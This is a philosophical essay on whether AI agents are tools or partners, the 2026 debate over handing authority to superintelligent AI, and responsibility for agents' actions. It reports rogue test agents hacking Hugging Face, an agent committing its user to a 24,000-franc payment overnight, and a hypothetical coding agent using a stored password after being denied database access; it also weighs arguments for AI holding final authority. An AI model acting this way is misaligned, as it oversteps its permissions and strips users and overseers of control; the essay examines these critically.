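Even if only humans have needs and machines exist to serve them, it also doesn't follow that humans should have authority over machines. A machine might serve those needs better if people couldn't overrule it. A parent puts a child's interests first without letting the child decide everything. People who favour handing decisions to AI can therefore agree with the tool view about purposes and human standing, and disagree only about who should make the final decision.

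### Whether calling AI a tool secures control

Calling an AI system a tool doesn't make it respond to anyone's reasons. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. The agents were OpenAI's own product, running in its own tests, but nobody controlled them the way a carpenter controls a hammer.

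People can lose control of even simple tools, as when a chainsaw kicks back and injures its user. A chain brake and some training keep a person in control of a chainsaw, and an AI system likewise needs limits, records and a usable way for people to intervene.

Margaryan would reply that the name matters indirectly, because how people talk about AI influences how they design and regulate it. This is plausible, since a team that thinks it is building a tool may design the controls more carefully, and a company may find it harder to blame a tool when something goes wrong. But if McCord is right that people tend to think of tools as neutral, users who regard a chatbot as a tool may be less alert to its influence on them, and calling it an agent might make them more careful.

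### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the companies building the most advanced AI began debating final authority and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines "handoverism", a term used by critics of the idea, as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future.

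Some people in the AI industry expect rule by AI without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. He saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, takes its title from this expectation. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, said people in the industry agree that the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good. He himself rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy".

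*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 25 November, cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in February for leaving decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

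Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought limits might be necessary on how independently AI systems build their successors. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products.

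The executives' stated positions are therefore very close. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Not everyone believes Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his earlier remarks, and Williams considers support for handover a reasonable inference from his writing. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements and considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already lets AI make some decisions.

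The best argument for handing over decisions to AI is that giving humans the final say can lead to deaths. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. The argument is even stronger against a right to overrule. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong and a doctor overrules it 50 times. She corrects a mistake in 10 of those cases and replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in the other 40. Her authority to overrule raises the number of wrong diagnoses from 20 to 50, and it would be hard to justify that authority to the 30 additional patients.

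By contrast, the best argument for giving humans priority holds even if AI makes better decisions. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question with older arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination, and he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". People who can vote out a government can help set its aims and correct it. They would lose both abilities under a ruler they couldn't remove, however competent.

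The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of authority. The hospital in the example gives up the final decision on each diagnosis, just as Ines gives up the final decision at the kerb. It can still count the errors and go back to its doctors if the system gets worse. This works because everyone agrees on what a wrong diagnosis is. There is no such agreement about good government, and measuring a system's success more carefully won't reveal that it has the wrong goals. The power to withdraw the arrangement therefore matters most where people disagree about the goals. A supporter of handover could answer that voters make terrible mistakes too, and might abolish a good system in a panic. That is true, but voters can reverse their mistakes as long as they haven't handed over power permanently.

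Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is less clear than his reply suggests. Distributing an economy's resources could be considered a task, but few decisions govern people's lives more. Many sensible decisions to delegate parts of lending, hiring and medicine could also add up, over time, to government by AI that nobody voted for. It may be more useful to ask, for each delegation, whether the people affected could still change its goals or end it.

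They might formally keep that power but be unable to use it. Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. Mowshowitz thinks that the companies have no workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as handing over control, except not building such systems.

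Ball is more hopeful. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued that people who had foreseen today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. But he conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. Such competition could take final authority away from people without their consent.

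## Whether people and AI systems can act together

Margaryan refuses to call AI a collaborator, but many people who work with it every day readily do. Whether they are right depends on what acting together involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of people in a park who run from all sides to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece there could make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers would be acting together. Searle attributes the difference to what the people in each case intend.

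### Two friends travel to Boston

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared intentions in terms of the ordinary intentions and plans of individuals. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) uses the example of two people, here called Ruth and Omar, who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both make the trip, and that it happen partly through the other's intention. This rules out Ruth planning to throw Omar into the trunk of her car.

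Ruth and Omar's plans have to mesh. Ruth may want the morning flight and Omar the evening one, but both intend to settle on arrangements that fit together. They also respond to each other on the way. If Omar can't manage his luggage, Ruth has a reason to help, because she intends for him to get there too. Each will normally keep going only as long as the other does, perhaps because going alone would be no fun. All this is largely out in the open, so each can know what the other intends.

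Bratman claims that these conditions are enough for acting together, not that every case must meet them. Ruth and Omar can have different reasons for going, and they needn't owe each other anything, though people who act together often do. Bratman imagines readers of Ayn Rand who play together in a string quartet while insisting that they have no obligations to one another.

Software has a better chance of counting as a partner in joint action under Bratman's account than under those of his main rivals, who require more. For Margaret Gilbert, people who act together are jointly committed, and none of them can withdraw without the others' agreement. Software could meet this condition only if it could have obligations. Searle thinks that intending something as a "we" is a basic capacity of biological minds, which can't be broken down into individual intentions, so software would fail his test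 however it behaved.

### A programmer and her coding agent

Suppose Nadia runs an online shop and asks a coding agent to move the shop's payment page to a new provider. The agent reads the code, proposes a plan, makes the changes, tests them and reports back.

Their plans can mesh. If the agent proposes to replace everything at once and Nadia wants small steps she can undo, she says so and it revises the plan. Some products also make the agent wait for her approval. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can require approval before it edits files, runs commands or sends requests over a network (Yao, *Acting with AI*, 2026). But in this arrangement the agent adapts its plans to Nadia's, and she may not intend to adapt hers in return.

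Responsiveness is also lopsided. The agent changes course when Nadia corrects it, and she changes her mind when it reports that refunds would stop working. But *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which presents a dataset on human collaboration, points out that in many current settings agents respond to instructions without actively inferring their partner's intentions or changes in thinking. Such an agent might not notice if Nadia went quiet because she was confused, while a good colleague probably would.

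It may not be clear whether the agent works through Nadia's intentions until they get in its way. Suppose she refuses it access to the live database, and it finds a stored password and goes in anyway. It might finish the job, but it would be treating her much as Ruth would treat Omar if she put him in the trunk. A session in which Nadia approves every request can't show whether the agent would do this.

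A joint intention is harder to establish. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, while the agents form sub-goals and plans. This doesn't rule out a joint intention, because Omar and Ruth can jointly intend to go to Boston even if Omar is going only because Ruth suggested it. But the agent's goal may be just a working payment page, and not include Nadia's part in producing it. Similarly, if Nadia would be just as happy for the agent to do everything alone, she doesn't intend that they do it together.

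Nadia and the agent also do not depend on each other to keep going in the way that Ruth and Omar do. Nadia could switch to a rival product halfway through, and the agent might work all night on a job she had lost interest in. Openness is easier to achieve, because she can read the agent's plan and log, though the log helps only if it is accurate.

Nadia also gives the orders, which takes the pair outside the cases Bratman set out to explain. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, and friends walking together but not a school trip led by a teacher. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extended the account to hierarchies. In his version, the person in charge intends the subordinate to build her orders into his plans, the subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. An obedient coding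 agent fits that description quite well, but it would still need to share the intention to do the job together.

Engineers often use a weaker definition. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) counts people and agents as cooperating when they pursue a shared goal by dividing up the subtasks, as factory workers and assembly robots do. Nadia and her agent cooperate in that sense, so part of the dispute is about words. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), think the words matter. Like Margaryan, they think collaborators must be of similar status, and they add that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and false peers. Their condition seems too strict for acting together, since a father can bake a cake with his four-year-old. They could still be right that a company shouldn't market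 its product as a colleague.

### Robots as junior partners

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots already collaborate with people. He sets aside the question of what they intend and asks what they can do. His grades of agency, each limited to a particular domain, run from simple to demanding:

| Agency | What it takes | Automated car |
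|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in response to the surroundings | Yes, it uses sensors to reach a destination |
| Principled | Keeping to rules while doing so | Yes, it follows traffic law |
| Supervised and deferential | Acting under an authority that can stop it or take over | Yes, the driver or the engineers can step in |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct | No, it can't discuss its reasons |

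A small child has much the same kind of agency, though in many more domains. Nyholm uses children to show when supervised agency is collaborative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are collaborating, even if she does most of the work. The car resembles the child raking leaves, because travellers, designers and lawmakers set its goals and other people supervise it. A military robot likewise serves goals that its commanders chose, and they will stop using it if it performs badly.

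Nyholm wants this to close the responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Its programmers can't predict its behaviour, its commanders' orders don't fully determine it, and a robot can't meaningfully be punished. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. A person who knowingly runs a dangerous machine that acts at random is responsible for the damage. There would be a gap only if the machine acted independently, as a robot would if it spontaneously appeared on a battlefield. Real robots act in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, so the humans are responsible. Similarly, if an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, we blame the adult even if the child holds the gun.

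After two crashes in 2016, the companies involved gave different answers about which humans are responsible. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a truck that the car's sensors had missed. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on how the people and the car collaborate. If the person in the car actively supervises it, responsibility falls on that person. If the company monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the company thinks it should, responsibility falls mainly on the engineers.

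The first answer depends on drivers actually supervising. If a company merely calls its customers supervisors, they may become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. Nyholm also limits his argument to machines that people can stop or update, and accepts that a robot beyond human control could create a real responsibility gap.

### The case for treating AI as an instrument

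Critics of Nyholm grant that these machines have supervised agency but deny that this makes them collaborators. Suppose a passenger tells her car to take her home. She intends to use the car to get there, and the car's goal, if it has one, is to reach her address. Neither needs to intend that they drive home together for the car to do its job. The car therefore fails Bratman's most basic condition for acting together, and the passenger's supervision doesn't change that.

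The critics offer a simpler account of responsibility. People have long used agents such as horses, guard dogs and police dogs as instruments. The seller of a police dog must train it properly and warn the buyer of the risks, and its handler must keep bystanders safe. Developers and users of AI have similar duties, which should be stricter because they have more control over a program than anyone has over a dog. An officer who deploys an armed robot, knowing that nobody can predict its behavior, is reckless and responsible for the result. If a well-tested machine that posed only a small, reasonable risk causes harm, there may be nobody to blame, but that is an ordinary accident, not a new kind of responsibility gap. The injured person might still be owed an explanation under strict answerability.

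The critics seem to be right that people use cars rather than collaborate with them. Nyholm infers collaboration from the person's role in setting the machine's goal and supervising it. By that test, a thermostat with a safety limit would also be a collaborator, since its owner chooses the temperature and can switch it off, but hardly anyone would say that the owner and the thermostat heat the house together. Treating the car as an instrument also leads to the same conclusions about blame without requiring a theory of what machines intend.

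### Many people and no shared plan

Both views are harder to apply when several people are involved with one machine. To find out who is responsible, Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. These could be five different people. For example, a car might run an errand for its owner by a route that the manufacturer's software chose. The car serves both the owner and the manufacturer, who share no plan and may want different things.

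If that car hurts someone, there may be what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want someone punished but nobody is a fitting target. Dividing the blame among the owner and dozens of engineers may leave each with a share that seems trivial beside the injury. Blaming only the company's head may be unfair if she could not have foreseen the crash. The software may also come from several firms that don't answer to one another. Nyholm admits he has no solution for such cases. Sometimes the problem is only practical, because investigators can't find out who was careless. But if everyone took reasonable care, a better investigation won't identify a culprit.

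A theory of "triadic agency" separates what produced an action from who is responsible for it. The triad is a user who wants something done, a designer who makes an artefact to do it, and the artefact itself. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The users were the managers, who wanted cars that performed well and passed the test, and the designers were the engineers who allegedly wrote the software. The fraud required managers, engineers and software, but only the people could be responsible because only they had intentions.

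Suppose Volkswagen's managers had instead asked an AI system to get the cars through the test, and it had come up with the same trick. Supporters of the theory would ask whether the managers who commissioned the system and the engineers who built it had considered that it might break the law. They focus on people for the practical reason that being held responsible gives people a motive to prevent harm, and they don't think the same works for software. They concede that they can't prove a program could never have intentions.

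Coding agents have made this example much more realistic. If Nadia's agent copied a competitor's code to finish the payment page, the theory would direct attention to her and the agent's developers, but it wouldn't show how to divide the blame between them.

### What has changed since the automated car

Unlike the cars that Nyholm discussed in 2017, the agents of 2026 can explain why they chose a plan, defend it and change it in response to a good objection. That brings them close to what he called responsible agency. Because he defined his grades of agency by what a system can do, he can't easily exclude them for lacking an inner life. But responsible agents defend or change their conduct on the basis of principles. An agent that abandons a sound plan whenever Nadia seems displeased doesn't do this, and neither does one whose stated reasons have nothing to do with its behaviour.

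Yao denies that current systems form joint intentions, have commitments or take part in real common knowledge, and says they create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. Yao supports the denial only with a 2004 article, which is weak evidence about present agents. Bratman's account is more permissive. He understands intentions by their role in planning and says their more complicated contents may be only implicit, consisting in dispositions such as being ready to react with "oh darn it!" after letting the other person down. If a coding agent reliably had the right dispositions, it would be hard to explain why it still lacked a joint intention.

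Successful coordination doesn't show that an agent intends to act with others. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), AI agents each worked on a task without being told that any other agent existed. They could save intermediate results in a store described as a convenience for their own use. In 213 of the 215 runs where a list showed an agent an entry written by another agent, an agent then read another agent's work. In a second implementation, this happened in 280 of 286 runs. The agents succeeded jointly only through the store.

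The paper stresses that none of this establishes that the agents intended to coordinate. A routine workflow instruction that nobody would have read as an invitation to collaborate made a large difference. Without it, three-quarters of the agents running on GPT-6 Astra never saved their own result after finding the store empty. These agents may have been more like strangers avoiding collisions on a crowded pavement than friends taking a walk together.

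Researchers could test the doubtful conditions more directly. They could see whether Nadia's agent leaves the database alone when bypassing her would be an easy way to finish the job, whether it offers to help when she struggles with a part of the work it doesn't need, and whether it checks if it should go on when she mentions in passing that she has given up on the new provider. A partner would do all three. An agent that did them only when explicitly told to would be useful, but it would be following orders well rather than acting as a partner.

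Such an agent would still be an unusual tool. Strasser (2024) argues that AI systems increasingly fall between persons and mere machines, and that philosophy has no vocabulary for this middle ground. Nadia's agent fits that description because it can plan with her and take correction but may not intend that they do anything together.

### The sponsorship at Davos

Courts have to decide cases involving AI agents even without a better vocabulary. Yao proposes a way for tort law, which decides who must pay for harm, to handle these cases. It uses Bratman's conditions to find where an interaction went wrong, without assuming that the agent was a real partner. The main evidence would be the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, approvals and the agent's actions.

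In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

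A court following Yao would first check the log for a goal that a human set and a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harm. If either is missing, the agent has drifted, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design while the user would not be liable. Yao compares this drift to an employee abandoning his work for his own purposes, for which his employer isn't liable. The court would also ask whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation.

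The Davos agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal, since buying a sponsorship was a way of getting him in, but the two never shared a plan that included the payment. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who decides how to do a job and whose client is generally not liable for the methods used. A general request for meetings therefore shouldn't make Heyneman liable for a five-figure commitment. The developer, or whoever deployed the agent, might be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to make contracts.

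The comparison with a human contractor explains why the client should not be liable better than it explains why the developer should be. A human contractor is liable for his own mistakes, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. To justify holding the developer liable, Yao likens the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. This is close to the critics' view of AI as an instrument. Bratman's conditions help to identify what went wrong, but the legal conclusions rest mostly on ordinary ideas about authorisation and defective products.

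Yao would require developers to build in requests for confirmation before high-risk actions, visible signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and records that nobody can secretly alter. The companies most likely to be sued often control the logs, so courts should count missing or selective records against them. California already bars defendants from escaping liability merely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Nobody has tested Yao's scheme against court decisions, and Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving requests without reading them.

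### Whether a partner gives a person more control

In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) think partnership can strengthen human control. They want designers to build AI agents as interdependent teammates. If a system adapts to new situations by itself, people stop understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. But people who try to monitor a complicated system alone are soon overloaded.

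In one example, a person wants to negotiate fairly with the help of an AI agent. Fairness might mean equal shares, shares in proportion to what each side put in, or shares according to need. The agent can calculate how an offer scores on different measures and warn her when something looks wrong. She can explain why need matters most in this case. Each can question the other's explanations, and they may discover a moral consideration that she had overlooked. They can also discuss changing how the system works, but she has to give the final agreement.

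This would be an improvement on an agent that silently follows instructions. The research-group leader's secretary agent, for instance, might have asked whether she really wanted to turn away 16 students in a week. But a well-designed instrument could ask that question too. The agent helps by looking for her reasons and telling her what it finds, and it can do both without sharing an intention with her.

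A full partner would also have a say. In Bratman's account, people who share an intention must fit their plans together and may bargain when they disagree. Gilbert would add that neither can withdraw without the other's agreement. If Nadia had to negotiate with her agent over access to the database, or needed its consent to stop, she would have less control than she has now. That might be fair if the agent had interests of its own, and Nyholm has separately questioned whether control is always worth having.

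People achieve many things with partners that they could never achieve alone, such as playing a string quartet. But quartet players usually want to play together, not just to have the music played, whereas Nadia just wants customers to be able to pay. Someone who values an activity because it is shared has grounds to want a real partner, and today's agents may not be able to be one.

People can also lose control by believing in a partnership that doesn't exist. Yao warns that people who treat an agent as a competent partner often trust it with more and check it less. Maya might have looked at the log on her first evening away if she had thought of her agent as a mail filter, but she would be more likely to let a trusted colleague work unchecked.

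## Whether agency is spread across people and machines

Asking whether Maya's agent is a tool or a partner assumes that she and the agent are separate and that each makes its own contribution to the reply to Tom. Some philosophers and sociologists reject this assumption. In their view, devices help to form people's goals, and even the people themselves, so people don't start with a finished goal and then pick up a device to achieve it. Theorists of technological mediation apply this idea to perception and moral choice, theorists of co-agency apply it to action, and supporters of the extended mind apply it to thinking.

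### How ultrasound changes a pregnancy

The philosopher Don Ihde argued that technologies shape almost everything people perceive and do, and that they often create something new to perceive. A radio telescope detects radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers have no unmediated view to compare its images with. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) extends Ihde's approach to ethics and argues that a device can change both what someone sees and what kind of decision-maker she becomes.

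His example is the two scans that Dutch clinics routinely offered during pregnancy, one at 10 to 12 weeks and one at 20 weeks. A fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 cm long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn. It also seems to float in space, because the image leaves out the mother's body. A scan may reveal the sex, so the parents can start using a name. All this encourages people to see the fetus as a person. The scanner's measurements also make it a possible patient. The thickness of a fold at the neck helps estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, and the later scan can show defects from heart conditions to a cleft lip.

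For Verbeek, the most important effect is on the parents. Dutch law allowed abortion until the 24th week under certain conditions, so once a scan shows a defect, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Refusing the scan is also a decision, especially where most people accept it. The scan can influence them in either direction, since the picture strengthens their attachment and the diagnosis may lead them to consider abortion. Asking only for the due date doesn't entirely spare them the decision, because if they know that the examiner may notice the neck fold, they will probably try to read her face.

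The first scan only estimates the risk of Down's syndrome. To be certain, a woman needs amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which by Verbeek's figure causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases. If 1,000 women with an estimated risk of 1 in 500 all had this test, it would find about two fetuses with Down's syndrome and cause about four miscarriages, nearly all of fetuses without the syndrome. Parents would differ on whether to accept those odds, but many had expected the scan to be only a first look at their baby.

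Verbeek is more convincing on how scans could change decisions than on how often they do. For the latter, he cites a 2006 newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in other settings, such as email. If Maya's mail program labelled Tom's message "needs an apology" and put a draft beneath it, saying nothing would become a choice she had to make.

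### Freedom as a relation to technology

Verbeek argues that people can be free even if technologies shape their moral choices. Nobody can get rid of everything that shapes them, so he locates freedom in how a person relates to those things. He draws on the late work of Michel Foucault, who studied how people in classical antiquity dealt with sexual desire. In Foucault's account, they tried to give their passions a form they could approve of, rather than deny them or simply obey a rule about them. Verbeek recommends the same attitude to technology.

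Expectant parents can exercise this freedom in several ways. They can refuse the scans or use them only to find out the due date. They can accept an estimate of the risk, to prepare for a child with health problems, but decline amniocentesis. They can also have every test, knowing what decisions may follow. These choices influence which decisions they will face, although they can't return to a time before ultrasound.

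Verbeek calls this an alternative to autonomy because he associates autonomy with a subject that no outside influence has shaped. Relational theories of autonomy don't require such a subject, and *From Relational Freedom to Autonomy* (Oie, 2023) proposes reinterpreting Verbeek's freedom as a kind of personal autonomy. That seems right, since parents who work out beforehand what they want to know are deciding by their own values. But they need information and time to do this, and a woman who first hears of the neck fold when the examiner frowns has had no chance to decide whether she wanted to know.

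Technologies also change the standards by which people judge them. Critics once condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but today it would be immoral to operate without it. Later approval of a technology may therefore show that people have learned something, or only that they have adapted, as Tom did when he decided that museums were gloomy. Patients can at least point out that anaesthesia makes surgery hurt less, a benefit that the early critics would have understood.

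### Noah and the wristband

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) use "co-agency" to mean that action arises from relations between people and machines and belongs to neither alone. Their main example is Noah, a composite case based on two research projects that tested sensors in psychotherapy for children and adolescents.

Noah was in kindergarten when COVID-19 reached Germany in 2020. His mother was pregnant, and he learned to wash his hands conscientiously to protect the family. Two years later he couldn't stop. He wanted soap that nobody else used, and eventually made his father use a different sink. The family gave in to avoid upsetting him. After three more years he finally has therapy, for 45 minutes a week, and a study offers him a wristband. It measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability, and gives him a gentle pulse when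 his stress rises, so that he can try techniques from therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

The boy's behaviour has become automatic, and the wristband's pulse prompts him to think. This reverses the usual idea of automation, in which a machine takes over something a person did deliberately. Resisting the urge still takes a lot of effort, but the pulse gives him a moment to choose. If all goes well, he regains an ability he lost to the disorder and eventually stops needing the wristband.

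However, Noah and his family will also learn from the pulses which situations upset him. If they start to avoid guests, he will feel calmer, but his therapists would count this as a failure, because avoidance reinforces his anxiety and restricts his freedom. He might also come to depend on the wristband to know how he feels, and so get little practice at noticing his own tension. Kropp and Renner imagine it prompting a calming exercise while he plays sport or during an early moment of physical intimacy.

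The number of pulses would fall whether he recovered or stopped seeing people, so it wouldn't distinguish the two. Taking the wristband away for a week would be more informative, because it would show how he copes and whether he still goes out.

Both Noah's goals and the researchers' may change along the way. To explain this, Kropp and Renner use the work of Andrew Pickering, who in 1993 described scientific practice as a "dialectic of resistance and accommodation". Resistance occurs when people try to make a device do something and it fails in a way they didn't foresee. They accommodate by changing the device, their method or their aim, and then try again. For example, the researchers may want very detailed measurements that the software they built on doesn't allow. They settle for coarser ones, and the therapists then have to set goals that coarse measurements can support.

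Pickering distinguishes people from things by attributing intentions only to people. A software library can obstruct a plan without having intentions. Kropp and Renner are less careful when they call automation "more purposive than most human behavior" because it follows if-then rules, since a system can follow rules without having a purpose. They also object that the theory of triadic agency, which reserves intentions for humans, overlooks how often people act automatically. Noah does act automatically at the sink, but that doesn't mean the wristband has intentions.

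They derive seven guidelines from the case. Some of the examples below are theirs, and others are added.

| Guideline | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revisability | Keep the design explainable and open to change | Therapists can adapt it for a child with unusual needs |
| Social responsiveness | Watch how a local solution spreads, and in whose interest | Schools start asking anxious pupils to wear one |
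| Internal and external coherence | Check what a change of setting or infrastructure does to people's rights | Noah's data move from a research server to a commercial cloud |
| Multicausality | Keep validating the data and models, because signals have many causes | Skin conductance and heart rate give contradictory signals |
| Unintended consequences | Make sure that people can still decide without the system | Noah practises noticing stress without the wristband |
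| Precaution | Map interactions and side effects with experts from several fields | Engineers and therapists trace what a calibration error would lead to |
| Human-centred design | Examine whose capacity to act the system helps or restricts | Noah gains choices, but his parents gain a way to monitor him |

Most of this is good advice even for someone who thinks only people act. The guidelines can also conflict. A clinic that keeps revising the wristband has to keep validating it and may never test one version long enough to know whether it works.

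### From Otto's notebook to a chatbot

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), claim that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination, but only about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not just to put it in place. If a brain implant turned the shape, it would seem natural to call the implant part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They propose a parity principle: if something outside the head does what would count as thinking inside it, then it is part of the thinking.

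Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

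*The Extended Mind* sets four conditions for Otto's notebook to count as part of his mind. The notebook must be constantly available, and Otto must be able to get at the information directly when he needs it. He must also automatically accept what he reads, and must have consciously endorsed that information in the past.

Some philosophers, including Brie Gertler, deny that such objects can be part of a mind. A critic might say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and then looks it up. Clark and Chalmers consider such explanations needlessly complicated, since nobody would say that Inga consults her memory to find out what she believes.

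A chatbot on a phone meets the conditions of availability about as well as a notebook. It does worse on past endorsement, because its answers are often new to the person reading them, whereas Otto wrote down the address himself. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes the word "midtended" for cases between intending something oneself and extending one's mind into something else. Maya's draft reply seems to be such a case. She intended to answer Tom, but most of the sentences were not in her mind until she read them. Nyholm (2023) considers whether AI might instead let people behave in artificially intelligent ways without extending their minds. For instance, a weak chess player who copies a program's moves plays very well but doesn't understand why the moves are good.

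The condition of automatic acceptance raises a different problem. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because only he writes in it, but automation bias leads people into error by getting them to accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. If a person checks her chatbot less, it better meets this condition for being part of her mind, but she has less control over what it adds.

Clark has since helped to apply the theory to language models. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model with the question. They called the result Digital Andy and considered whether it was an extended system, with the database as its notebook. They concluded that it was not, though much of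 its ability to answer questions about Clark's work depends on the database. One difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, while a separate program searches the database before the model receives anything.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, draw on another article Clark published in 2025, about extending minds with generative AI. They argue that this requires "co-regulation", in which person and system constrain and adjust to each other. The person sets the goals and makes the value judgements, while the system finds patterns and combines information. The system should also show its sources and uncertainty, and prompt the person to check when the stakes are high. They warn against unstructured delegation, in which the system gradually takes over the evaluation as well. Because a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, where a search engine leaves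 people to compare sources, people may feel that they understand something when they have lost the means to check it.

Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that outside constraints can't make AI safe, because AI influences people before they begin to deliberate, by filtering what they consider. The experiments with biased autocomplete support the claim about influence. But the conclusion doesn't fit the OpenAI test agents that hacked Hugging Face, which weren't part of anyone's thinking and plainly needed outside constraints. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their claims may not carry over from chatbots to agents that work for long periods, and that nobody has validated the framework directly. They suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from an AI's suggestions, but the results would need careful interpretation, since people also agree with advice because it is right.

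### Who answers when agency is spread

If Noah gets worse, his parents will want someone to explain what went wrong. Hearing that agency is a property of the network won't help them much. In 2003, Aaron Smith raised a similar problem for theories of mediation. He argued that it is difficult to hold anyone responsible without a human "prime mover", and that there always is one, even in complicated cases where that person is hard to find. Verbeek replies that this underestimates how much technology contributes to moral decisions.

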